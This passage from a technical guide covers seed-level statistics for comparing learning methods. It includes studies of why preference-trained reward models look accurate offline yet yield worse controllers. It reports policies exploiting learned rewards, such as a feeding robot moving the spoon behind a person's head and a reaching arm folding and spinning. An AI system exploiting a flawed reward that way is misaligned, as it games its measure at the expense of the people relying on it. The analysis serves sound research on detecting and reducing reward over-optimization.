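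These are paired t intervals, which at 30 seeds are usually close to bootstrap intervals. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap over 30 seeds on each of four robot-learning tasks, but it compares types of exploration noise rather than adaptation methods. Neither study uses preference labels, so neither tests how an adaptation signal learned from preferences performs over 30 seeds.

### Decision rules for the difference

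Before the experiment, the team should choose the smallest gain that would matter in practice. Suppose the team chooses 100 points of return for the ant and treats any difference between −100 and +100 as negligible. It can then draw one of these conclusions from the 95% interval for the difference.

| Interval for the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 150 to 400 | The method gives a gain that matters |
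| 20 to 300 | The method helps, but perhaps too little to matter |
| −150 to 250 | Unresolved, since a useful gain and a serious loss are both plausible |
| −250 to 60 | A useful gain is unlikely, and the method may do harm |
| −60 to 70 | Any difference is negligible |
| −300 to −40 | The method makes the policy worse |

An effect can be real but negligible. Pagadala decided in advance to treat two controllers as practically equivalent if the interval for their difference in error lay within ±0.25 Hz. At low sensitivity, the fixed linear model's error was 0.050 Hz higher than a neural network's, with an interval of 0.038 to 0.063. The network was therefore better, but the whole interval lies within that range, so the two controllers count as practically equivalent.

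In another comparison, the largest average difference at any sensitivity was 0.052 Hz. Pagadala had set no equivalence margin for this comparison and claimed only "closeness, not equivalence". A margin chosen after seeing the results can always be made wide enough to include them.

Showing that two methods are equivalent takes about as many seeds as detecting a gain. Equivalence tests usually check whether a 90% interval lies inside the band, because they test each end separately at the 5% level. If the true difference is exactly zero, the number of paired seeds needed for an 80% chance of success is about

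n = 8.6 × (s_diff / b)²

where s_diff is the standard deviation of the paired differences and b is the half-width of the band. With 30 seeds, the narrowest band that a team can expect to confirm extends about 0.55 standard deviations either way.

If the true difference is not zero, equivalence is harder to show and may be impossible. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) compares simulated controllers wired like a real nervous system with rewired versions, using an equivalence band of ±0.10. After 20 seeds, a rough simulation suggested that one comparison would need about 100 seeds to show equivalence and that another was unlikely to show it with any number. In the second comparison, the rewired version led over the first ten seeds, but the original wiring led by 0.031 over the next ten, with an interval of −0.068 to 0.152.

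### Why "includes zero" does not mean "no effect"

An interval that includes zero may also include effects large enough to matter. For example, Vicco Zarate and Vicco tried another formula for setting the search effort, which raised the success rate by 6.0 points, with an interval of −0.3 to 12.4. These results are compatible with a gain of 12 points but not with a loss of even one point. They estimate that resolving the question would take about 79 seeds.

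They had decided in advance to adopt a new formula if it used significantly fewer simulator steps and its success rate was not significantly lower. As they acknowledge, this treats a loss that is not significant as no loss. The success-rate condition is easier to meet in a small experiment, because wide intervals usually include zero. This did no harm here because neither formula they tried used significantly fewer steps. A better rule would set the largest acceptable loss, such as five points, and require the interval to exclude any larger loss.

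Some recent studies of learned controllers make the distinction explicit. *PolicyAttention* (2026) reports an interval containing zero as unresolved rather than as evidence of equality. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) uses separate labels for "not supported" claims and "inconclusive" results. The researchers defined these labels while the final test was running but before they read any of its output, although defining them before the test began would have been better still.

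Calculating an interval for the difference between two methods is much better than comparing their separate intervals. In the CartPole study, the success rate was 38.5% for the bare agent (95% interval about 31 to 46) and 24.7% with the archive (about 17 to 33). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Two independent averages with equal standard errors differ significantly at the 5% level when they are 2.77 standard errors apart, but their 95% intervals overlap until they are 3.92 apart. Requiring a gap between the intervals is therefore equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level, which misses many real differences. With paired seeds, the gap requirement can be even stricter relative to a paired test, because separate intervals ignore the pairing.

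Comparing two effects by whether each is significant is also misleading. The archive significantly harmed the bare agent (−13.8 points) but not the agent with search (−4.4 points). This does not show that search protects against the harm, because the interval for the 9.4-point difference between the effects includes zero. It runs from about −5 to 23 if the effects are treated as independent.

### The GuanDan study

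One study shows how positive and negative results for the same training signal can all be correct. In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained policies through matches against copies of themselves. GuanDan is a Chinese card game between two teams of two. A match lasts about 12 rounds, and the team that wins a round advances by one to three levels.

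In the baseline method, every action in a round receives the same training label:

label = levels gained in the round + match result

The levels are negative if the other team gained them, and the match result is +1 or −1. A two-level gain in a match that the team wins therefore gets the same label whether it happened early or in a tense finish. The new method adds a third term, β × ΔΦ, where Φ is a model's estimate of the team's chance of winning the match, ΔΦ is the change in that estimate during the round, and β is the term's weight.

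Zou and colleagues first checked whether the value of a level gain depends on the state of the match. They compared a model that predicts the winner using the same weight for every gained level with one that lets the weight vary with the state. On 390 unseen matches, the second model lowered the log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.0048 (interval 0.0020 to 0.0077). The improvement was less than 1%, and two other accuracy measures did not reliably improve. The signal has real predictive value, but this test gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

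They then trained the baseline and two strengths of the new method from the same starting policy, with five seeds each. The weaker version did better, so they kept it and trained five more pairs under a preregistered plan, meaning they had recorded the analysis in advance.

Playing strength was measured in pairs of matches, with the teams swapped between the two matches of each pair. The score is the share of pairs in which a policy won both matches minus the share in which it lost both. A score of 0.10 corresponds to winning 55% of matches.

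| Comparison with the baseline | Average advantage | 95% interval | Seeds with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds 1 to 5 | +0.034 | −0.080 to 0.147 | 3 of 5 |
| Seeds 6 to 10, preregistered | −0.056 | −0.083 to −0.030 | 0 of 5 |
| All ten seeds | −0.030 | −0.084 to 0.025 | 3 of 10 |
| One selected checkpoint, from seed 1 | +0.143 | 0.103 to 0.183 | – |

The selected checkpoint is better than its baseline, winning both matches in 293 of 1,000 new pairs and losing both in 150. Its interval accounts only for chance in the matches. The other intervals describe the average effect over training runs, which can be zero or negative even though some runs benefit.

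The result for seeds 1 to 5 is too uncertain to contradict the replication either. Its interval comes from a bootstrap over five seeds, and such intervals tend to be too narrow. A t interval from the same five differences runs from about −0.16 to 0.22. Zou and colleagues also retested these policies on new matches.

| Training seed | First test, 200 pairs | Retest, 500 pairs | Direct retest, 500 pairs |
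|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.145 | +0.128 | +0.128 |
| 2 | +0.135 | +0.182 | +0.074 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.102 | −0.160 |
| 4 | +0.155 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.140 | −0.038 | −0.068 |
| Average | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.006 |

In the first test and the ordinary retest, each policy played the starting policy, and the advantage is the difference between the two policies' scores. In the direct retest, they played each other. The apparent gain for seed 4 disappeared in both retests, while seeds 1 and 2 stayed positive and seeds 3 and 5 stayed negative. The new signal was therefore followed by real improvements in some runs and real losses in others.

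The midpoint of +0.034 and −0.056 is −0.011, but the pooled average is −0.030. That implies an average of about −0.004 for seeds 1 to 5, close to the result of the direct retest. The pooled figure therefore probably uses newer test matches for those seeds.

The replication is less conclusive than it looks. Its five differences have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, which random variation in match results alone could produce. In the direct retest of seeds 1 to 5, the standard deviation was 0.11. With that spread, five seeds would give a margin of about ±0.14 instead of ±0.03. The agreement among seeds 6 to 10 may be partly luck, so the ten-seed interval is a safer basis for a decision.

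Zou and colleagues had set +0.05 as the smallest gain that matters in practice, equivalent to 2.5 percentage points in match win rate. The pooled interval runs from −0.084 to 0.025, so a useful average gain is unlikely and the signal could be harmful.

Another experiment compared the true signal with a shuffled one, using five seeds per arm. The arm with the true signal scored 0.032 lower than the arm with the shuffled signal (interval −0.182 to 0.117). Rescaling the baseline's labels, without any new signal, raised its score by 0.036 (interval −0.119 to 0.190). Both intervals are far too wide to settle whether the meaning of the signal mattered.

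More training doesn't seem to separate the two methods. Over eight rounds, both kept improving against the starting policy, but the gap between them moved back and forth across zero. Zou and colleagues also found no clear explanation in the predictor's accuracy or signal strength.

One possible reason is that the signal added little that the network could not already learn, because the network observes the match state and its labels include the final result. The label also gives good and bad actions in a round equal credit. Once the signal changes the policy, it plays different matches and learns from different data.

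### BAPR and its follow-up

The next method had clear average gains but failed the test its researchers had set. *BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) simulates a robot, HalfCheetah, whose control system reverses some of its motors, so that a command to push forwards makes them push backwards. The set of reversed motors changes every 250 steps among four known patterns.

BAPR uses one policy trained for a single pattern. A separate network uses the body's motion to estimate which pattern is active, and the program then reverses the affected commands to cancel the fault. The table shows average returns over ten new training seeds.

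| Arm | Average return |
|---|---|
| BAPR's policy without any correction | 340 |
| SAC, trained on all four patterns | 2,287 |
| BAPR | 3,297 |
| BAPR's policy with the true pattern known | 3,422 |

BAPR closes 96% of the gap between no correction and perfect knowledge of the pattern. Its average gain over SAC is 1,010 points, with an interval of 392 to 1,628. Zhang and colleagues averaged each policy's results over three streams of events, so the interval is based on ten runs. Both controllers trained for 8.4 million steps, but the equal-budget comparison is incomplete because BAPR's estimator needed additional labelled data.

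The preregistered rule required a positive interval and also required BAPR to beat each competitor on at least eight of ten seeds and in at least 24 of 30 combinations of seed and event stream. BAPR beat SAC on seven seeds and in 23 combinations. The results also missed a requirement that the true-pattern arm beat SAC by at least 10% on eight seeds, so Zhang and colleagues reported the overall result as a failure.

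That verdict is compatible with the positive interval, because the verdict concerns consistency across seeds and the interval concerns the average. The count of wins is also noisy. A method that truly wins on 80% of seeds will win fewer than eight out of ten about 32% of the time. On the three seeds where BAPR did not beat SAC, even with perfect knowledge of the pattern the result differed from SAC's by only +2.3%, −2.3% and +4.1%, so the main weakness there was the underlying policy rather than the estimator.

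A follow-up with five new seeds and consistently recorded software versions gave returns of 3,612 for BAPR and 2,006 for SAC, and BAPR was ahead on all five seeds. Adding these to the original ten would make 12 wins in 15, or exactly 80%, and could make the failed requirement look satisfied. Zhang and colleagues kept the two results separate. The follow-up came after the first verdict and reused the same test streams, so pooling the results would amount to adding seeds until the method passed. The follow-up alone is useful further evidence of an average gain.

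On a simulated reaching task, Zhang and colleagues also compared BAPR with a SAC policy that received the same estimates of the active pattern as BAPR and learned for itself how to respond. BAPR still scored 7.6 points higher over five seeds, with an interval of 5.3 to 10.0, so access to the estimates cannot by itself explain its advantage.

### Leg damage with 108 tasks and 36 conditions

The 108 tasks in Kim's study of the damaged six-legged robot repeat conditions, which is a problem because two tasks with the same damage are likely to give similar results. Kim combined three kinds of damage, three legs, two levels of friction and two moments of damage into 36 physical conditions, and tested each with three seeds that generate the pool of candidate gaits.

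Kim's method predicts how well each gait will hold up over time and uses short trials to correct the predictions. The baseline also learns from trials which gait to try next, but it uses a simpler model that ignores the damage. Kim resampled the 108 tasks and later added a check that resampled the 36 conditions, keeping each condition's three seeds together.

| Outcome, compared with the baseline | Difference | Interval, resampling tasks | Interval, resampling conditions |
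|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the final gait (0 to 1) | +0.106 | 0.065 to 0.150 | 0.062 to 0.153 |
| Quality over the whole recovery (0 to 1) | +0.044 | 0.014 to 0.075 | 0.008 to 0.082 |
| Failure rate, percentage points | −27.8 | −37.0 to −18.5 | −39.8 to −16.7 |
| Failure rate after amputation | −22.2 | −38.9 to −5.6 | −47.2 to 0.0 |
| Failure rate after fracture | −19.4 | −36.1 to −5.6 | −41.7 to 0.0 |

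The gain in final quality remains almost unchanged. The reductions in failures after amputation and fracture become uncertain because each is based on only 12 conditions.

Compared with the no-adaptation arm, which keeps the original gait, Kim's method raised final quality by 0.086, with an interval of 0.046 to 0.131 when resampling conditions. For quality over the whole recovery, which also counts the movements made during trials, the gain was only 0.009, with an interval of −0.018 to 0.037.

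The two measures differ most clearly when the damage locks a leg's joints. The original gait still works fairly well in that case, so trying out worse gaits makes the robot walk worse during the search. Final quality rose by 0.098, but quality over the whole recovery fell by 0.035, with an interval of −0.090 to 0.020. Whether the gain survives therefore depends on whether the operator cares more about the final gait or about how well the robot walks while finding it.

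Kim trained the prediction models once and fixed them before the test, so neither set of intervals covers the variation from training them again.

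## Why a preference-based signal can look good offline and train a worse controller

Suppose a team has no good hand-written reward for the damaged ant's gait, so it trains a reward model on preference labels for pairs of short clips. The model gives the labellers' preferred clip the higher score in 95% of new pairs. The team then trains the ant further with these scores as its reward, and the ant walks worse than before.

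In several experiments on simulated robots, preference-based reward models looked good offline but trained worse controllers. The models had learned to order stored pairs of clips correctly, which is all that the usual training loss and accuracy check measure.

### The Bradley–Terry loss and held-out accuracy

Most reward models for control use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into the probability of a preference. The network gives each step a reward r(s, a), where s is the state and a the action. The score r(A) of a clip A is the sum of the rewards over its steps. The probability that a person prefers clip B to clip A is then

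P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = S(r(B) − r(A))

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising

loss = −average of log S(r(preferred clip) − r(rejected clip))

For one pair, the loss is 0.13 if the preferred clip leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels determine only score differences between clips. The labels also don't directly constrain the scores for behaviour that no clip contains, which depend on how the network generalises.

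The team measures held-out accuracy by keeping some labelled pairs out of training and counting how often the model scores the preferred clip higher, by any margin. Pairs that the labeller could not decide have no right order, so they can't be counted as correct or incorrect. If most stored pairs contrast a good walk with a fall, a model can reach 97% accuracy without being able to rank two similar gaits.

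In *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) found that small differences in accuracy are a poor guide for choosing a reward model. They trained policies for three simulated robots with ten seeds, using preference labels computed from the true reward. They chose the training settings once by the policy's return and once by the reward model's accuracy. The table shows their results for the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

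| Robot | Return, settings chosen by return | Accuracy | Return, settings chosen by accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 89.1% | 2,621 | 89.4% |
| Ant | 2,918 | 85.6% | 2,751 | 87.9% |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 92.1% | 745 | 93.2% |

Some loss of return is expected in this comparison, because no other criterion can beat choosing by return on the same runs. The loss is only 4% to 6% on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Hopper the settings with 1.1 points higher accuracy gave a policy with 44% less return.

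### Features that fit the labels for the wrong reason

A reward model can order the stored pairs correctly by using a feature that merely correlates with good behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies this problem on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target. In the second task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

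For each task, a program labelled 52,326 pairs of episodes according to the true reward. Tien and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, trained policies on the learned reward, and compared them with policies trained on the true reward. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned score of the first policy | Learned score of the second |
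|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that on every task, training found behaviour that the reward model scored far above the correct behaviour, so a failure to find high-scoring behaviour can't explain the results. The gaps in success on Reacher and itch scratching are too large to attribute to three unlucky seeds. The feeding result is harder to interpret, because an average of 60% could mean three mediocre policies, or two good policies and one that failed completely.

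The errors came from correlations in the training data. In nearly all the feeding episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth fitted the labels about as well as the absolute distance did. But a policy can keep lowering the signed distance by moving the spoon past the mouth, and the robot moved it behind the person's head. In the Reacher data, fast joint movement correlated weakly with high reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

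Removing joint angles and velocities from the reward model's inputs greatly improved performance on Reacher, since neither affects the true reward. It did not help on the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.

Leaving out an input that matters can be just as harmful. In a separate feeding experiment, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs described the food and 4% of the time when they did not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the task did not require that information.

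The accuracy figures also rest on less data than they appear to. Tien and colleagues tested each model on 1,770 pairs, but these are all the possible pairs among 60 episodes, so one unusual episode appears in 59 of them. An interval for the accuracy should therefore be computed by resampling episodes rather than pairs, for the same reason that an interval for a training method is computed by resampling runs.

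### Overestimates and behaviour outside the data

The spinning arm reached speeds that the labelled episodes hardly contained. Once training rewards a behaviour, the policy produces more of it, and the states it visits move away from the stored ones. Tien and colleagues found that, on the stored data, reward models trained on noisy labels could look closer to the true reward than models trained on clean labels. On the states that the trained policies visited, the clean-label models were closer. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than one with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

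Optimizing against a reward model also favours candidates that the model overestimates, much as choosing the best of ten variants favours lucky ones. Suppose a learned score is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, the highest-scoring of 256 candidates then scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and half of that lead is error.

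The chosen candidate is still better than average in this example. Independent errors shrink the gain from optimization but don't turn it into a loss. For performance to fall, the errors have to favor worse candidates in the region that optimization reaches, or the search itself has to do some harm. Researchers call it over-optimization when further optimization of a learned reward lowers true performance.

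Keeping the policy close to the stored data can also fail as a remedy. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the data, performance became even worse. They estimated the distance with another learned network, and the policy could exploit that network's errors too.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from a policy π that maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. For the best such policy,

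r(s, a) = β log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + β log Z(s)

The term Z(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when two actions in that state are compared. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

loss = −average of log S( β log[π(a_w|s) / π_ref(a_w|s)] − β log[π(a_l|s) / π_ref(a_l|s)] )

where a_w is the preferred action and a_l the rejected one. The log-ratio now takes the place of the reward model. It fits the same stored pairs, and the labels still don't determine what the policy should do in states that no pair covers.

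The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can lower it by making the rejected action much less likely, even if the preferred action becomes less likely too. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw a version of this problem in *PrefPI* when they used DPO as a baseline for steering robot policies. The loss fell because the policy became worse at reproducing rejected samples rather than better at reproducing preferred ones. They had to cap the rejected-sample part of the loss to make training stable.

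The coverage problem is easier to see when test episodes can run longer than those in the training data. Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, trained an agent to look up insurance rules before a decision on whether to cover a medical procedure. At each step the agent retrieves another passage or stops. The training episodes had three to eight steps, while test episodes could run for up to 20.

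Ordinary DPO for sequences compares the probabilities of whole episodes. Sharifullin and colleagues report that this method did not extend beyond the episode lengths in the data, though they give no scores for it. They then paired single actions taken at the same step of a better and a worse episode. The policy trained on these pairs made the right decision on 92% of 200 test requests, after an average of 10.6 steps.

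The per-step pairs also came only from the first eight steps, so the number of steps covered cannot explain the improvement. One possible reason is that the agent's input contains the request and an average of the passages retrieved so far, but no step count, so a state at step 12 may resemble one at step 6. The study's significance tests compare test episodes, so they apply to the trained policies and not to the two forms of DPO in general.

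A policy that imitated the stored episodes also reached 92%, but it never stopped before the 20-step limit, even though every episode in its data had stopped much earlier. Each episode contains only one stop, so retrieving another passage was probably the more likely action to imitate at any given step.

### The "Goodhart in the Planner" experiments

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of over-optimization in control. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their controller searches for good actions while it runs, so they could vary the strength of optimization without training a new policy each time.

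The controller applies model predictive path integral control (MPPI) to plans from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At every step, it makes 256 noisy copies of the policy's plan for the next 20 steps, simulates them, and adds up the reward model's scores for each. It then averages the copies, with weights proportional to exp(total score/λ), and carries out the first action of the average.

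The temperature λ sets how hard the controller searches. A very high λ gives all copies the same weight, so there is effectively no search. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search, where nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring copy. In the main experiments, the controller ran its plans in the task's own simulator, so errors in predicting the robot's motion cannot explain the failures.

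| Task | Who labelled the pairs | Number of pairs | Agreement with the true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Crowd workers | 2,000 | 73% |
| Hopper | Crowd workers | 2,000 | 64% |
| Opening a drawer, sliding a plate, opening a window | A program that makes random mistakes | Up to 2,000 | 86% to 88% |
| Opening a drawer | Bakshi and Bose, without knowing which clip was which | 300 each, 500 in all | 98% of decided pairs |
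| Sliding a plate | The same | 300 | 97% of decided pairs |

Most results are averages over ten runs, from five reward-model seeds and two starting states. The main results for the learned reward models use 20 runs. The next table gives true returns, with successful runs in brackets for the robot-arm tasks.

| Controller | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
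|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10 of 10) | 852 (10 of 10) | 1,051 (10 of 10) |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
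| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

In all five columns, harder search on the learned reward lowered the true return. On HalfCheetah, the drawer and the plate, hard search on the true reward beat the cloned policy, so the search method works when the scores are right. On Hopper, hard search made the robot fall before the end of most episodes even with the true reward, because a 20-step plan is too short to show that a fall is coming. The reward model therefore causes only part of the loss on Hopper.

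The human-label reward model for the drawer had the highest held-out accuracy, 0.97, but produced the worst controller. At every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The arm pulled at a point about 10 cm in front of the handle.

Bakshi and Bose traced this failure to near-ties. The labeller could not decide 55 of the 300 pairs. When a program ordered all 300 by true return, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. Removing 55 pairs at random did not change that result, so having fewer labels was not the problem. When they instead removed the 55 undecided pairs, the drawer never opened, even though the remaining pairs were all in the correct order. The controller chooses among 256 slightly different versions of one plan, so it needs the close comparisons that people find hardest to make and that held-out accuracy leaves out.

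Similar failures occurred with other kinds of scoring. A reward model that used camera images ordered held-out drawer pairs about as well as the original one (0.87 against 0.88), but hard search with it opened the drawer in only one of ten runs. Bakshi and Bose also tested a simpler method that scores several noisy actions and carries out the best. This helped with 2,000 labels, but with 500, picking the best of 16 gave a return of 530 on the drawer, compared with 755 for a single unscored noisy action.

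Harder search sometimes helps. On the window task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. With 2,000 program labels, it also raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but the return on the plate task still fell from 977 to 319.

### High accuracy with a correlation of 0.07

Bakshi and Bose derived a short formula for how much a search gains. It applies to a variant of the planner whose weights rise in a straight line with the score. For copy i, let J_i be the true return and Ĵ_i the learned one. The weight relative to equal weighting is

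w_i = 1 + (Ĵ_i − average Ĵ) / λ

with negative weights set to zero. While no weight reaches zero, the gain in average true return from reweighting the copies is

gain = average of (w_i − 1) J_i = Cov(J, Ĵ) / λ

The distance s that the weights have moved from equality is the square root of the average of (w_i − 1)², which equals the standard deviation of Ĵ divided by λ. Substituting this gives

gain = ρ × σ × s

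Here σ is the standard deviation of the true return across the copies, and ρ is the correlation between the true and learned returns across them. Searching harder raises s, but whether that helps depends on ρ, which is a property of the planner's own proposals, not of the stored pairs.

With 500 program labels on the drawer, the reward model had held-out accuracy of 0.88 but ρ of only 0.07. If the 256 scores follow a bell curve, the lowest is about 2.8 standard deviations below the average, so the first weight reaches zero when s is about 0.35. At that value of s, a perfect reward model would gain 0.35σ. The drawer model would gain 0.07 × 0.35σ, or about 0.025σ.

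If true and learned returns jointly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of ρ means the model orders a share 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly. For ρ = 0.07, that is 52%, so the model did barely better than chance on the plans it had to choose between, although it ordered 88% of the stored pairs correctly.

A correlation of 0.07 is still positive, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the return fell. Noise in the copies explains the rest. Averaging many copies cancels most of this noise, which is why equal weights scored 852 on the drawer, close to the cloned policy's 898. Hard search follows almost a single copy, so it loses this benefit. Bakshi and Bose estimate that the noise in one copy lowers the return by between 0.7σ and 2.2σ in most settings. Under the bell-curve assumption, picking the best of 256 copies with ρ = 0.07 recovers only about 0.2σ. To recover even 0.7σ,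 ρ would have to be about 0.25. On the window task, the noise lowered the return by only 0.33σ and selection recovered 0.7σ to 1.0σ, so harder search helped.

The value of 0.07 applies to states that the cloned policy visits, and the reward model ranked plans even worse in the states that hard search reached. Over a whole drawer episode, selecting plans by the learned reward lowered the true return by 151 points with 500 program labels and by 373 with human labels. Selecting them by the true reward raised it by 632.

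A poor offline result can be just as misleading. On Hopper, the per-step correlation between the learned and true rewards was only 0.08 on the labelled data, but ρ on the planner's proposals was 0.66.

### Calibrating the search and labelling where it goes

Since ρ on the proposals matters most, Bakshi and Bose estimated it directly. They took 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, ranked each pair by true return, and counted how often the reward model gave the same ranking. From this they estimated how much the model's errors vary across proposals, and set the search strength to give the best guaranteed result for errors of that size. If the estimated correlation is zero or negative, the controller doesn't search.

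They repeated the calibration with five sets of 100 pairs. On the drawer and the plate, every run succeeded, and the controller kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return, which is much better than hard search but worse than running the cloned policy with no planner. With human labels, all five calibrations switched the search off. The method beat the cloned policy on Hopper (539 against 502), but on the window task it was conservative and missed some of the available gain.

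A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate. If the model orders 52 of them correctly, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is about 42% to 62%, which corresponds to a ρ between −0.24 and 0.36.

Ranking by true return is also impossible on a real robot, so a person has to judge. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model also did the calibration, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs, compared with all ten when the other person did it. A labeller cannot reveal a mistake that the reward model learned from them. Both people called about 70% of the proposal pairs ties, and correcting for the ties raised the first person's result to ten of ten.

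Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than labelling the same number of extra stored pairs. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 stored pairs, ran the planner with it, and labelled 250 new pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834 on the drawer, compared with 504 for 500 stored pairs. Subtracting a penalty where five reward models disagreed raised the score to 975, with success in all ten attempts. Without the penalty, it took 2,000 stored pairs to reach about that level.

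These remedies need more testing before anyone can rank them. Most comparisons have ten runs. By success rate alone, 8 of 10 with the new labels is not clearly better than 11 of 20 without them. All the tasks are simulated, the reward models are small networks, and the human labels come from two people.

### Evidence that better preference learning gives better policies

Some results suggest the opposite. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trained reward models on the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Its control experiments took the strength from the true difference in return, which is a cleaner signal than people would provide. It compared the resulting policies with policies from the standard Bradley–Terry loss, using five runs of each.

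| Task | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, ResponseRank | Final return, standard | Final return, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99.5% | 99.8% | 5,084 | 5,345 |
| Swimmer | 94.8% | 97.9% | 21 | 168 |
| Walker2d | 99.6% | 100.0% | 2,532 | 2,364 |
| Merging on a highway | 84.5% | 84.3% | 11.6 | 12.1 |

Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with three levels of noise in the rewards used to generate the labels. Across all 16 comparisons, ResponseRank had higher accuracy in 15 and a higher final return in 12. Its return was lower in three of the four Walker2d comparisons.

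Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the intervals often overlap. On Swimmer without noise, ResponseRank's five returns had a mean of 168 and a standard deviation of 145. The most consistent gains were in highway merging, where the two methods' accuracies never differed by more than one percentage point. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that ResponseRank learns a better-shaped reward, in which the sizes of the differences are more useful. If so, the study supports learning more from each preference but gives little support for choosing a reward model by its accuracy.

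The stored data may also have made this setting easier. The clips came from policies saved at many stages of training, from novice to expert, so they probably covered most of what the new policies did.

In the PrefPI study, Rho and colleagues made large changes on a physical robot arm by collecting new preferences as the policy changed. In each round, the arm performs a task 30 to 50 times and a user selects the best attempts. PrefPI trains one version of the policy on the selected attempts and another on all successful attempts so far, then exaggerates the difference between the two to produce the policy for the next round.

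After three rounds and 150 attempts, the arm lifted a cube 19.8 cm instead of 10.7 cm while moving it to a plate. With a preference for speed, it finished the task in 10.8 seconds instead of 19.8, and with a preference for throwing, it threw the cube 4.5 times as far. It still succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in most rounds. Rho and colleagues don't state how many times they repeated the physical training, so these results are best read as evidence about the particular policies they trained.

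These gains are compatible with the failures in the planner study because the labels covered new behaviour as the policy changed. For the same reason, Rho and colleagues retrained the reward models in their baselines every round. A model trained only on the first round might not score later behaviour reliably.

New labels don't remove every risk. Strong steering in simulation lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points, and on one lifting task success fell to about 30%. PrefPI also did better when the starting policy had learned from a wider range of lifts. It raised the lift to about 24 cm with more than 85% success when the original lifts were between 12.5 and 17.5 cm, but reached only about 20 cm with about 50% success when they were all between 14 and 16 cm. These are averages over three seeds.

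### Reward-model seeds and policy seeds

Training a reward model is also random, so two models trained on the same labels can score new behaviour differently even when their held-out accuracy is equal. A team that trains one reward model and then uses it to train 30 policies has 30 policy seeds but only one reward-model seed.

Suppose σ_reward is the standard deviation that comes from the choice of reward model, and σ_policy the standard deviation between policies trained on the same model. With M reward models and K policies on each, the variance of the average return has the same form as for training runs and test episodes:

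Var = σ²_reward / M + σ²_policy / (M × K)

The next table uses invented values of 200 points for both standard deviations and 30 policies in every row.

| Reward models | Policies on each | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 203 |
| 5 | 6 | 97 |
| 10 | 3 | 73 |
| 30 | 1 | 52 |

If training a reward model takes little compute, the best design is to train a separate one for each policy. When several policies share a reward model, a bootstrap should resample reward models and keep each one's policies together.

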